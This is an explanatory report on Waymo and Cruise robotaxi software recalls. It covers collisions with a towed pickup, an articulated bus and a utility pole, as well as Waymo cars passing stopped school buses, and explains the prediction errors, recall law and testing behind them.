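# Repeat failures with unusual vehicles and objects in the Waymo and Cruise robotaxi recalls

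## How a driverless car decides what to do, and what a recall of its software means

A robotaxi is a taxi that a computer drives. Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, and Cruise, which General Motors controlled, ran fleets of them on American streets with nobody behind the wheel. Four of the recalls they filed between April 2023 and December 2025 concern vehicles and objects that the software handled badly. A Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix, and a third Waymo car hit a utility pole there. Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin, among other places, drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The remedy in each recall was new software rather than replacement parts, and the recall for the pole crash also included a new map.

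### From the sensors to the brakes

Engineers call the hardware and software that do all the driving an automated driving system, or ADS. Waymo (2020) explained its system through four questions that human drivers also have to answer: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? The answers depend on each other, for example when a robotaxi is following a car down a city street and that car slows.

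Before its cars drive anywhere, Waymo builds a three-dimensional map of the place, with curbs, lane markers, crosswalks, traffic lights and stop signs. A car finds its position largely by matching live sensor data against that map, and does not rely on GPS (Waymo, 2017). The software therefore has the shape of the road in advance, but only the sensors can detect the car in front.

Perception is the part of the system that detects, classifies and tracks objects. It uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to cover the full circle around the car, out to about 300 metres according to Waymo. Perception picks an object out of the sensor data, labels it a car, and then tracks it as the same car from one moment to the next. Tracking matters as much as labelling because a single snapshot shows only where the car is, and the system needs several to calculate its speed.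 Perception then passes on a description, such as a car in this lane, 20 metres ahead, travelling at 13 metres per second and slowing.

Prediction uses that description to estimate where the other car will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses the estimate and the map to choose the robotaxi's path and speed. If the chosen speed is lower than the current speed, the robotaxi brakes.

A hypothetical example shows how much braking depends on prediction. Suppose a robotaxi is 20 metres behind another car, both are travelling at 13 metres per second (about 29 miles an hour), and the car ahead brakes at 3 metres per second squared. That car will stop after 13²/(2 × 3), or about 28 metres. The robotaxi therefore has 48 metres in which to stop, and can do so by braking gently, at a steady 1.8 metres per second squared or so. Now suppose the sensors still detect the other car and the brakes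 work, but for two seconds the software wrongly predicts that the car ahead will hold its speed. The planner does not brake during that time, so the robotaxi covers 26 metres and must then brake at 3.8 metres per second squared to stop in the remaining 22. If the error lasts three seconds, only 9 metres remain and the robotaxi must brake at about 9.2 metres per second squared, which is roughly the limit for tyres on dry asphalt.

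Two of the four recalls resulted from prediction errors. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) attributes the bus collision to a wrong prediction, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) does the same for the truck. The pole recall involved perception and the map, and the school bus recall involved both prediction and planning.

The real software is less neatly divided than this chain of parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model with two components at its front end. The faster one fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and "embeddings", lists of numbers that later stages compute with. The slower one, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles scenes that need more interpretation. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows both feeding a decoder that outputs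 predictions about other road users together with the car's own driving actions. Because prediction and planning share components in that design, it may be hard to change one without affecting the other. It is unclear how closely the diagram matches the software of 2023 and 2024. The recall reports still use the terms perception and prediction, which are good enough for following them.

### Safety drivers, driverless operation and remote assistance

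Companies usually test such a system first with a safety driver, a trained person in the car who watches the road and takes over when the system errs. Driverless cars run without one. In its application to run driverless cars, Waymo stated that everyone aboard, including its own employees, is only a passenger, and that it keeps a separate fleet with test drivers. The industry calls this kind of automation Level 4. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 system does all of the driving within set areas or conditions and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails.

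Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car. It is easy to mistake for remote control, but the person does not drive the car. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a Waymo car with nobody in it had stopped for a school bus in Austin one morning in January 2026. The system sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A safety driver in the car could have braked, but the agent only supplied an input to the ADS, which did the driving.

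### Hazards without a broken part

Older safety engineering for car electronics dealt mostly with faults such as a dead sensor or a short circuit. Neither company reported a broken part in any of the four recalls. A separate international standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without such a fault. Its central term is *functional insufficiency*, which can lie in the specification, when the designers never said what the car should do in some situation, or in performance, when they did say but the system cannot manage it well enough. The standard excludes electronic faults, which ISO 26262 covers, but includes remote assistance where the advice could lead to a hazard.

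An insufficiency can remain in the software for years without causing harm. It can cause harm only when the car meets a *triggering condition*, which ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* defines as a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event. Developers can test for the conditions they have thought of. For the rest, under the standard, they must show that the chance of meeting an unknown and unsafe scenario is low enough, which is much harder.

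A later Waymo recall, outside the four, involved both insufficiencies and a triggering condition. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was going on, though every part of the cars may have worked as built. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two explanations, which could apply singly or together: the system failed to recognize the construction zone, or it put too high a priority on avoiding other hazards on the freeway. These are the insufficiencies, and the triggering condition was a row of cones closing off the next lane, with gaps wide enough for a car.

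### What a recall is

In law, a recall is a report followed by a remedy. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify the owners and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle defects and recalls.

The detailed rules are in Part 573 of Title 49 of the federal regulations, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). A manufacturer must file a report within five working days of determining that a defect is safety-related. It must identify the recalled vehicles or equipment and explain how they differ from similar ones outside the recall. It must also give their number and the share it believes have the defect, and describe the defect, the danger and the remedy. The report must include a chronology of the events that led to the manufacturer's decision,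 which makes these reports useful after an accident.

The five days are counted from the company's decision, not from the crash. Cruise's car hit the bus on March 23, 2023, Cruise decided on March 29 to report it, and the report is dated April 3. Waymo made its decision about eight weeks after the two collisions with the truck.

Part 573 applies to vehicles and equipment "transported beyond the direct control of the manufacturer", but Waymo owns every car in its recalls. A company could perhaps argue from this that it does not have to file a report with NHTSA. Neither Waymo nor Cruise made that argument in the four reports. Both mentioned ownership to explain why they had no owners or dealers to notify, and Waymo also mentioned it to explain how it knew which software each car was running.

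A company can recall software because NHTSA treats it as equipment. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) took the position that "motor vehicle equipment" includes programs, code, the data that computers run on, and later updates. The bulletin is guidance without the force of law, but the companies have filed recall reports for their software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), on the utility pole, lists two recalled components, the ADS software and the ADS map.

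The same bulletin helps explain how a single low-speed collision with a pole could lead to a recall of 672 vehicles. For most defects, NHTSA looks for a "significant number of failures", which courts have interpreted as more than a trivial number. When the root cause of a hazard in software is known, however, the agency considers that a defect exists even if nothing has yet failed on the road. The remaining question is whether the defect creates an unreasonable risk of future crashes. In each of the four reports, the company stated that 100 percent of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

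Cruise wrote of a "voluntary report", and Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, announced a "voluntary software recall" over the school buses. These recalls were voluntary in the sense that the company made the decision and NHTSA did not order it, though the agency may still have pushed for them. Waymo discussed the truck collisions with NHTSA on five dates before it filed, and wrote that it was filing "to fulfill relevant notification obligations". NHTSA had had an investigation open for almost two months when Waymo recalled the school-bus software. Once a manufacturer has decided that a defect is safety-related, it must report the defect and provide a remedy.

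The remedy need not take any cars off the road. The U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance* section requires the manufacturer to remedy the defect free of charge and lets it choose how, with repair as one option. For a robotaxi, repair means a software update. In all four cases the company had finished installing the update before it filed its report, so by its own account no car was still driving with the faulty software by then. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles, yet the cars in Atlanta kept carrying passengers, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) explained. A company can still choose to hold cars back. After the construction-zone events, Waymo restricted freeway driving and began to resume freeway trips only in late June 2026, when the new software was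 reaching the fleet.

Two federal agencies, NHTSA and the NTSB, follow such cases. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicle systems meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve the systems before they go on the road. Once they are in use, NHTSA can open an investigation and demand answers, as it did in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses. It can order a recall if the manufacturer will not act, and a company that fails to report a defect risks civil penalties. NHTSA can also investigate whether a recall remedy was adequate, even if the company regards the recall as finished. It opened an investigation of this kind, called a recall query, into the school-bus remedy in November 2026. The NTSB investigates, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it has no regulatory power and cannot compel a company to adopt them.

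### The four recalls

Only the truck was hit more than once, by two cars several minutes apart. The bus and the pole were each hit once. The school-bus recall concerns a behaviour that recurred across the fleet for weeks. It led to no collision, but Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for it.

| Company | NHTSA number | Vehicles | What happened | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 23E-029 | 300 | Car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco | One collision |
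| Waymo | 24E-013 | 444 | Cars hit a towed pickup truck in Phoenix | Two collisions, same truck |
| Waymo | 24E-049 | 672 | Car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley | One collision |
| Waymo | 25E084 | 3,067 | Cars drove on past stopped school buses | Repeated passings, 12 citations, no collision |

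## The towed pickup truck that two Waymo cars hit within minutes

On the morning of December 11, 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards through Phoenix, with the pickup hanging out to one side. Two driverless Waymo cars hit the pickup within minutes of each other. Neither car had a passenger, and nobody was hurt. Hope (2024) reported in *Two Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Crashes Lead to Software Recall* that the collisions led to recall 24E-013, the company's first.

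### The two collisions

The tow truck was driving straight along a center lane that traffic from both directions shares for left turns, which Waymo called improper in its recall report. Part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. The first Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left side touched the pickup. The tow truck did not stop. A second Waymo car then touched the same pickup, which was still partly in both lanes.

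NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and Waymo filed a report for each collision. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the report for the first car, *Report 30270-7013* (2024), lists it as driving south at 35 mph at 10:25 Pacific time. The copy for the second car, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6878* (2023), lists it as driving east at 23 mph near an intersection at 10:27. The tow truck had apparently turned left between the collisions and continued in the middle lane of another road. Waymo wrote of "several minutes" between the two contacts, but the listed times are two minutes apart, so one of them may be slightly off.

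The impact speeds were lower than those speeds because the pickup was moving in the same direction as the cars. Waymo described both relative speeds as low but gave no figures. The second collision still left one vehicle needing a tow, presumably the Waymo car, since the pickup was already being towed.

The public version of the recall report is dated February 16, 2024, which would be two working days past the deadline if Waymo made its decision on February 7. But NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), a letter of February 14, acknowledges a report dated February 13 and requires an amended one. NHTSA wanted Waymo to describe the recalled component and explain how it had chosen the affected vehicles. The recall report identifies the situation in which prediction could fail, but Waymo marked the field for the cause of the defect "not reported", and NHTSA did not ask for the cause.

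### Why the pickup stayed at an angle

According to the recall report, the rearmost axle of the towed vehicle had "a significant steer angle applied". The pickup was being towed backward, so its rearmost axle was its front axle, the one that steers. The front wheels were rolling on the road while turned to one side.

A wheel rolls in the direction it points. When a tow truck drives straight and the pickup behind it is not rotating, the pickup's wheels move straight ahead, so they must also point straight ahead. If they are turned 20 degrees relative to the pickup's body, the body must sit at 20 degrees to the road.

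The angle also returns to the same value after a disturbance, which is why it lasted. If v is the speed, L the distance from the hitch to the rolling axle, γ the angle between load and tow truck, and δ the steer angle of the wheels, then γ changes at a rate of −(v / (L cos δ)) × sin(γ + δ), assuming a hitch near the tow truck's rear axle and no skidding. An ordinary trailer has δ = 0, so any angle shrinks towards zero as the truck drives straight. With turned wheels, the angle settles at −δ instead and stays there as long as they stay turned.

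Waymo has not published the angle, but 20 degrees would be enough to put part of the pickup in the next lane. If the tow truck were in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, and the pickup were 2 metres wide with its front end 4.5 metres behind the hitch, the pickup's outer front corner would extend about 0.7 metres over the line.

### What the software may have expected

Most vehicles on a road move forwards or backwards along their length, so the direction a car points is a good clue to where it is going. The clue often comes early, because a car changing lanes turns before it has moved far sideways. But the direction the towed pickup in Phoenix pointed was a misleading clue to its path.

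Waymo has not published a record of its software's prediction, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a tow truck pulls a pickup straight ahead at 10 metres per second (about 22 mph), with the pickup angled 20 degrees to the road. After three seconds, the pickup has moved 30 metres along the road without shifting sideways. Software that predicts the pickup will travel in the direction it points would place it 30 × sin 20°, or about 10 metres, to the side, which is nearly three lane widths. The predicted sideways shift is already 3.4 metres after one second.

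In Phoenix, such an error would have produced a predicted path that led away from the Waymo car. The pickup's tail was at the hitch in the turn lane and its nose trailed in the Waymo car's lane, so a line from nose to tail ran forwards and to the left. A pickup following this line would have cleared the Waymo car's lane in a second or two, and the planner would have had little reason to slow the car.

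The software may instead have recognized the pickup as a towed load and predicted that it would swing back into line behind the tow truck, as a trailer does after a turn. It would then also have predicted a clear lane. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which fits either explanation.

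Neither explanation requires the sensors to have missed anything. Such software updates its predictions many times a second, using the latest measured position. It could have located the pickup correctly each time and still predicted that the pickup would be out of the way a second later. Waymo has not explained why the car didn't brake in time when the pickup was already partly in its lane.

Published models can easily build in this assumption. *Social-WaGDAT* (2020), a neural network for predicting how road users will move, passes its output through a "bicycle model", which treats a vehicle as if it had one front and one rear wheel. The paper gives the vehicle's turning rate as (v / l) × sin β, where v is its speed, β is the angle between its direction of motion and its long axis, and l is a length, usually the distance from its centre to its rear axle. A vehicle in this model can move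 at an angle to its axis only while it turns. At 10 metres per second, with l at 2 metres and β at 20 degrees, it would turn at about 98 degrees per second, or a full circle in under four seconds. The pickup was not turning relative to the road, so to fit its motion, the model has to get either the direction of travel or the rotation wrong.

Without such models, a network that has learned from data can output paths that no car could drive. *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) builds the geometry of a two-axle vehicle into the network and clips acceleration and steering to an allowed range. *TPK* (2025) calls the bicycle model a common simplification that balances accuracy against simplicity. This constraint makes predictions more believable for almost every car, but it also rules out the real path of a pickup being towed at an angle.

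A simpler approach would have been to rely on the pickup's measured motion, since several successive positions would have shown that it was moving straight ahead, whichever way it pointed. A planner could also treat any vehicle partly in its lane as an obstacle until the vehicle has left. But a robotaxi that did this everywhere would slow for every car making an ordinary lane change or turn, and some of that braking would surprise the drivers behind. Waymo said only that a new software release contained the remedy, so it is unclear whether it chose something like this or a narrower fix for towed vehicles. The release began reaching the fleet nine days after the collisions.

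### Modelling a truck and its load as linked bodies

The more thorough solution is to represent the tow truck and the pickup as two bodies with a joint between them. Companies were working on this well before the collisions. *Tracking articulated objects* (Sheng, Das and colleagues, 2022), a patent for Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a vehicle as two rectangles that rotate about a shared pivot. A single rectangle fits badly once the vehicle bends, because it has to cover a lot of empty road. The software predicts each part separately and then corrects both, using the fact that they must meet at the pivot.

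The software first has to recognize that two objects are connected. *Predicting articulated object states* (2024), a later Zoox patent, applies rules to pairs of boxes to decide whether they form one jointed object, then predicts the rear part from the front part. *Tracking of Articulated Vehicles*, a patent application, tracks the parts independently and then tests for a link. It also estimates quantities such as the hitch position and trailer angle. A pickup facing backwards behind a tow truck is probably harder to link than a trailer behind a tractor, because the pickup and the tow truck each look like a complete vehicle.

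*Improved Tracking of Articulated Vehicles in Self-Driving Applications Using Phantom Observations*, by Xu, Kingston and Djuric at the driverless-truck company Aurora, compares four ways of tracking a tractor and trailer. It uses about 100,000 samples of large vehicles from Texas highways. The simplest method puts one box around the whole vehicle. The usual method tracks two boxes independently, describing each with 12 numbers that cover its position, orientation, speed, size and so on. A joint model describes both boxes together with 24 numbers and accounts for the hitch. The paper's own method keeps the two boxes separate but uses one part to calculate how the other should be moving, then feeds the result, called a phantom observation, back as if it were a measurement.

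The table gives some of their errors relative to two independent boxes, so values below 1 are better. The last column is for a tractor partly hidden from the car behind by its trailer.

| Method | Turning trailer: position | Turning trailer: orientation | Turning trailer: velocity | Tractor ahead: velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3.74 | 6.62 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Two independent boxes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
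| Joint model | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| Phantom observations | 0.96 | 1.23 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The joint model matches the physics most closely and located the turning trailer best, but it estimated the speed of the tractor ahead less accurately than two independent boxes did. Xu and colleagues attributed this to the model's many parameters, which made it hard to tune. One update also took about three times as long as a phantom update of a single part, or around 50 percent longer than phantom updates of both, and this delay adds up on a highway full of trucks. Some inputs, including the hitch position, are also hard to measure from another vehicle.

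A linked model in its standard form would perhaps not have prevented the collisions in Phoenix. Xu and colleagues' equations assume that the trailer's wheels are fixed in line with the trailer, which is the δ = 0 case above. If a pickup starts at 20 degrees behind a tow truck driving straight at 10 metres per second, with 3.5 metres from hitch to axle, these equations reduce the angle to about 1 degree within a second. The model would again predict that the pickup would move out of the Waymo car's lane.

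*A Kinematic Modeling Framework for Prediction of Instantaneous Status of Towing Vehicle* also hypothesizes that each towed unit follows the path of the towing vehicle, but Waymo's recall report describes a vehicle "persistently not tracking behind the towing vehicle". Equations exist for trailers with steerable wheels, and adding the steer angle would have been enough to describe the pickup. That angle is hard to estimate from outside. Checking whether the pickup stays at an angle to the tow truck while the truck drives straight would probably work better than trying to see the pickup's wheels.

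Much of the research concerns a truck's own trailer, which is an easier problem because the truck can carry sensors for the purpose. Waymo holds a patent, *Lidar-based trailer tracking* (Chen, Lauterbach and colleagues, 2021), on using lidar on a driverless truck to track the angle of the trailer behind it. Even for a truck's own trailer, methods based purely on geometry often set the angle to zero while the truck drives straight, according to *Hybrid Machine Learning for Articulation Angle Estimation of Truck-Semitrailer Combinations* (2026), which uses cameras partly for that reason. *Mind the Hitch* (2026) had to build its dataset of bending trucks in a simulator, also with cameras on the truck and trailer.

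### Was it "exceptionally rare"?

Waymo wrote in its recall report that it is "exceptionally rare" to encounter a combination of vehicles that could cause this collision, but gave no count, rate or method to support this. It also wrote that further analysis had confirmed the low likelihood, but did not publish that analysis.

The filing contains some indirect support. The production dates of the recalled systems run from March 17, 2022, to December 20, 2023. If all the software from that period had the weakness, the weakness was on the road for almost 21 months before the first contact that Waymo reported. The conditions are also demanding, since the vehicle has to be under tow with its trailing wheels turned, the angle has to last, and part of the vehicle has to be in the path of a Waymo car.

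By February 2024 Waymo had driven over 10 million miles without a driver. The two cars hit the same truck while running the same software, so the collisions count as one occurrence rather than two independent ones. With one occurrence in 10 million miles, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 2 million miles to one in 400 million. This estimate covers only encounters that ended in a collision. Waymo cars may have passed other angled loads safely from two lanes away, and nobody outside the company can count those.

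"Exceptionally rare" is plausible per mile but less reassuring for a fleet, because a company that drives ten times as far should expect to encounter ten times as many such trucks. Once this one was on the road in Phoenix, the chance that another Waymo car would encounter it was evidently not small.

A search of crash reports and news coverage found no other case in which a Waymo or Cruise car hit a vehicle being towed at a persistent angle. The search could not be exhaustive, because Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* lists 2,686 reports but only for vehicles that match the fleets the site tracks, and such data excludes near misses.

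Collisions with tow trucks and ordinary trailers are easier to find, and two happened before the Waymo cars hit the towed pickup. In January 2023 a tow truck reversed into a stopped Waymo car in a Phoenix parking lot, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which mentions no towed load. That August a driverless Cruise car and the trailer of a turning semi-truck collided in San Francisco. Cruise said that its car had stopped and the truck had kept coming. Mihalascu (2023), in *Cruise Robotaxi Collides With Turning Semi-Truck In San Francisco*, suggested that the car may not have recognized that the truck was swinging wide for a turn. That would be a related weakness, since it also involves predicting where a long, jointed vehicle will go, but he had only a video and the company's statement as evidence.

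In two later cases, a moving Waymo car touched a stationary trailer. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10274* (2025) describes a car clipping the lowered lift gate of a car carrier in San Francisco at 4 mph. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11836* (2025), a car touched a parked truck's flatbed in Phoenix at 1 mph while driving around it. Both look like misjudged clearances rather than wrong predictions of movement.

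More often, the Waymo car was stopped and a trailer hit it. In May 2025, a box truck's trailer backed into a waiting car in Los Angeles (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10673*). That December, the trailer of a truck turning right hit another waiting car in Brisbane, California (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13507*). In May 2026, a camping trailer came loose in San Francisco and rolled into a stopped car (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15194*).

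None of these repeats the Phoenix condition, which is weak evidence that the fix works. The evidence would be stronger if Waymo's cars had met many badly towed vehicles since January 2024, but Waymo has not published that number.

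## The articulated bus that a Cruise car ran into from behind

Modelling a long vehicle as linked bodies does not always help. On March 23, 2023, almost nine months before the collisions in Phoenix, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise's software had recognized that the bus could bend, and its prediction was wrong as a result.

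### The collision on Haight Street

The car was driving itself along Haight Street in San Francisco when a city bus pulled out of a stop ahead, entered the car's lane and stopped. Cruise told California regulators that the car had struck the bus's rear bumper, according to Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash*. In Cruise's blog post *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, chief executive Kyle Vogt put the speed of the impact at about 10 mph. The crash damaged the car's front fender and injured nobody. Vogt called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable".

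Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives three conditions for the fault, which had to occur in this order:

1. The system detected both the front and the rear section of an articulated vehicle.
2. The vehicle then moved so that its rear section completely hid its front section.
3. Within a few seconds of that, the vehicle slowed down close to the robotaxi.

A bus leaving a stop can easily meet the first two conditions. While it pulls out at an angle, a car behind it can detect the sides of both sections. When the bus straightens up in the lane, the rear section blocks the car's view of the front section. A red light or a queue of traffic can then make the bus slow down. This bus was moving as city buses routinely do, unlike the pickup in Phoenix, which was moving in a way that few drivers ever see.

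### How the hidden front overrode the visible rear

The software went wrong in the few seconds after the front section disappeared from view. It had last detected the front section moving forward, and it predicted that this would continue. It also predicted that the rear would follow, since the two sections were connected. When the bus driver braked, both sections slowed, but the planner was still receiving a prediction that the whole bus would keep moving forward, so it started braking too late.

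The rear section of an articulated bus does follow roughly the same path as the front, where the driver steers. If the rearmost axle is 12 metres behind the front one and the bus is travelling at 8 metres per second, the delay is 1.5 seconds. Software that can detect the front can therefore predict where the rear will go.

Speed has no such delay. The joint holds the sections together, so on a straight road they slow down at the same time. The speed of the visible rear therefore showed how fast the hidden front was moving at that moment. Cruise's software could have used the connection to infer the front's state from the rear's, as Xu and colleagues' phantom observations do for a tractor partly hidden by its trailer.

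Cruise has not published the software's calculations. The software may have correctly measured that the rear was slowing but ignored this when predicting how the bus would move next. Or its prediction of the front's movement may have distorted its estimate of the rear's current speed. The first explanation fits the blog post better, because Cruise contrasted the predicted actions of the front with the "actual actions" of the rear. The company has not explained what made the car brake.

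### Why trackers keep hidden objects in memory

Objects on a street often hide one another, so it makes sense for software to keep track of things it cannot currently detect. Suppose a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second passes behind a parked truck and is out of view for two seconds. If the tracker deleted the cyclist immediately, the planner might turn across their path. When the cyclist reappeared, the system would have to treat them as a new object and take several measurements to work out their speed. A tracker with memory instead keeps advancing the cyclist's estimated position at 5 metres per second, so it can predict fairly well where and when they will reappear.

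Trackers commonly repeat two steps. They predict an object's current position from its last known position and speed, then correct that prediction with a new measurement. When the object is hidden, there is no new measurement, so the tracker relies on the prediction alone, which engineers call coasting.

A coasting estimate gets worse quickly. If the tracker assumes constant speed but the hidden object brakes at *a* metres per second squared, the estimated position is wrong by ½*at*² metres after *t* seconds. For braking at 2 metres per second squared, that is 1 metre after one second, 4 metres after two and 9 metres after three. A well-designed tracker therefore increases the uncertainty of its position and speed estimates over time, and eventually deletes the object. Cruise's software may have done this, which would explain why the fault required the bus to slow down within a few seconds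 of its front disappearing.

If lidar has a clear view of the place where the cyclist should be and detects nobody there, the tracker can delete the cyclist. This check could not work for the bus, because the rear section always blocked lidar's view of the place where the tracker estimated the front section to be.

But the software could have checked the front's speed against the rear's. To illustrate a simple method with invented numbers, suppose the bus was travelling at 8 metres per second when its front disappeared from view, and two seconds later it has slowed to 5. The stored speed of the front is still 8, but its uncertainty (its standard deviation) has grown to 2 metres per second. The sensors measure the rear at 5, with an uncertainty of 0.3. A standard method weights each estimate by one divided by the square of its uncertainty, which gives the front a weight of 0.25 and the rear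 a weight of about 11. The combined estimate is 5.1 metres per second, so the stored speed has little effect.

If the software instead treated the remembered speed as a new measurement, also with an uncertainty of 0.3, the combined estimate would be 6.5. If it used only the front to predict the rear, the estimate would be 8, and the bus would not appear to be slowing. Cruise's description is closest to this case.

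### How late the car could brake

Cruise did not publish the car's speed before it braked or its distance from the bus, so the numbers in this example are invented as well. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 8 metres per second (about 18 mph) with a 10-metre gap between them. The bus brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the car can brake at 4.

The bus stops after 8²/(2 × 2), or 16 metres, so the car has 26 metres in which to stop. Braking takes 8²/(2 × 4), or 8 metres, which leaves 18 metres for the car to travel before it brakes. At 8 metres per second, it covers those 18 metres in 2.25 seconds, so it avoids the bus if it starts braking within about that time.

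That is a fairly generous limit, and there would be evidence that the bus was slowing well before then. Until the car brakes, the gap after *t* seconds is 10 − *t*² metres. After one second the bus is 9 metres away, whereas a prediction based on constant speed would give 10. Lidar usually measures distance to within a few centimetres, so an error of a metre should be obvious. After two seconds the error is 4 metres. The bus's rear brake lights would presumably have been on too.

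If the car starts braking after 2.75 seconds, only half a second past the limit, it is 2.4 metres from the bus and travelling 5.5 metres per second faster. Braking reduces the difference to about 4.5 metres per second, or 10 mph, before the car hits the bus. Cruise gave the same impact speed, but the inputs here are invented, so the match is not evidence of how long the real car waited.

### What a test before release would have needed

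Cruise traced the fault to a software release of January 12, 2023, 70 days before the crash. The recall also covers early versions of a second release, whose name contains the date February 9. Any testing of that release before it reached the cars evidently missed the fault too.

Cruise did not explain what had changed on January 12. If its cars had braked normally behind articulated buses until then, the fault was a regression, like the one Waymo later introduced into its cars' behaviour around school buses.

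To catch the fault, a test would have needed an articulated vehicle that showed both its sections, straightened until the rear hid the front, and then braked within a few seconds. The robotaxi would also have had to be close enough behind for a delay of a second or two to matter. It would have passed a test with an ordinary bus, or one in which the articulated bus kept moving or waited too long before braking.

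The simulator would also have to hide the front section of the bus from the car. Some driving simulations save computing time by leaving out the sensors and giving the prediction software a list of objects with their true positions. The front of the bus never disappears in such a simulation, so the fault never appears. Recordings from real cars do capture the front being hidden, but the bus in a recording brakes only when the real bus did. Engineers would have had to find a recording in which the bus braked at the right time, or alter the braking and the sensor data in another recording.

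Even then, one scenario might not have been enough. Cruise reported that similar incidents were extremely unlikely in its simulations after the crash, even under very similar conditions. The outcome depended on the positions of the vehicles, the car's speed and the moment when the bus slowed. If one variation in 1,000 led to a collision, engineers would need to run about 3,000 random variations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one collision.

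Testing only for collisions is therefore inefficient. A better test would compare the predicted position of the bus with its actual position a second later. In the braking example above, that prediction is a metre off whether or not the car hits the bus, so this test would reveal the fault in far more of the variations.

Cruise could have made the same comparison with data from the road, since its cars encountered articulated buses every day. After the crash, it investigated how often the problem had occurred before and reported no other collisions. But it published no figures on late braking or near misses behind articulated vehicles, which would be a much better measure of how common the fault was.

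Engineers could probably have thought of this test. Each of the three conditions is ordinary, and anyone who follows an articulated bus away from a stop will see the first two. Once engineers had written a special method for predicting how jointed vehicles move, they had good reason to check what the software would do when half of the vehicle was out of view.

### Google's test car and a bus in 2016

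A self-driving car had hit an articulated bus before. On February 14, 2016, a Lexus SUV from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, struck the side of a transit bus in Mountain View, California. According to Google's account in Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the car had pulled to the right-hand edge of a wide lane to prepare for a right turn, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. It stopped, waited for some vehicles to pass, and then moved back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph while the bus was passing at 15 mph.

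The Lexus had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield. The safety driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, also expected it to slow or stop. He did not intervene (Pritchard, 2016, *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus*). The video from the bus shows little more than a car's length between the bus and the vehicle in front of it, so the Lexus had little room to move into.

Google's account does not mention that the bus was articulated, but press reports from the time do. A spokeswoman for the transit agency said the car struck the "pivoting joint" in the middle of the bus, according to Carrier Management (2016). A San Francisco Chronicle article, reposted as Consumer Watchdog's *Google Self-Driving Car In Fender-Bender With VTA Bus*, also describes an articulated bus. The photographs that Pritchard described show scrapes on both sides of a door and the car's radar stuck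 between the door panels. This damage does not quite match a blow to the joint, but the scratch along the bus was long, so both descriptions may be right.

The Google collision only partly resembles the Cruise collision. Both cars detected an articulated bus and predicted its movement wrongly, but Google's car misjudged whether the bus would give way. That error didn't depend on the joint or on any part of the bus being hidden, so the car would presumably have made the same mistake with a rigid bus. Google's correction, also unrelated to bending, was to change the software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield.

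The trained safety driver in 2016 did not prevent the collision because he made the same wrong guess as the software. In 2023, however, a person behind the wheel would probably have braked, because the back of the bus was in plain view and the bus was slowing down.

Google and Cruise both ran extensive simulations of their bus crashes afterwards, a similarity that matters for testing. Google had taught its cars to keep to the right-hand side of wide lanes only several weeks before its crash, and that new behaviour put the Lexus beside the sandbags. It examined thousands of variations of the event in its simulator only after the crash.

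### Cruise's left-turn recall in 2022

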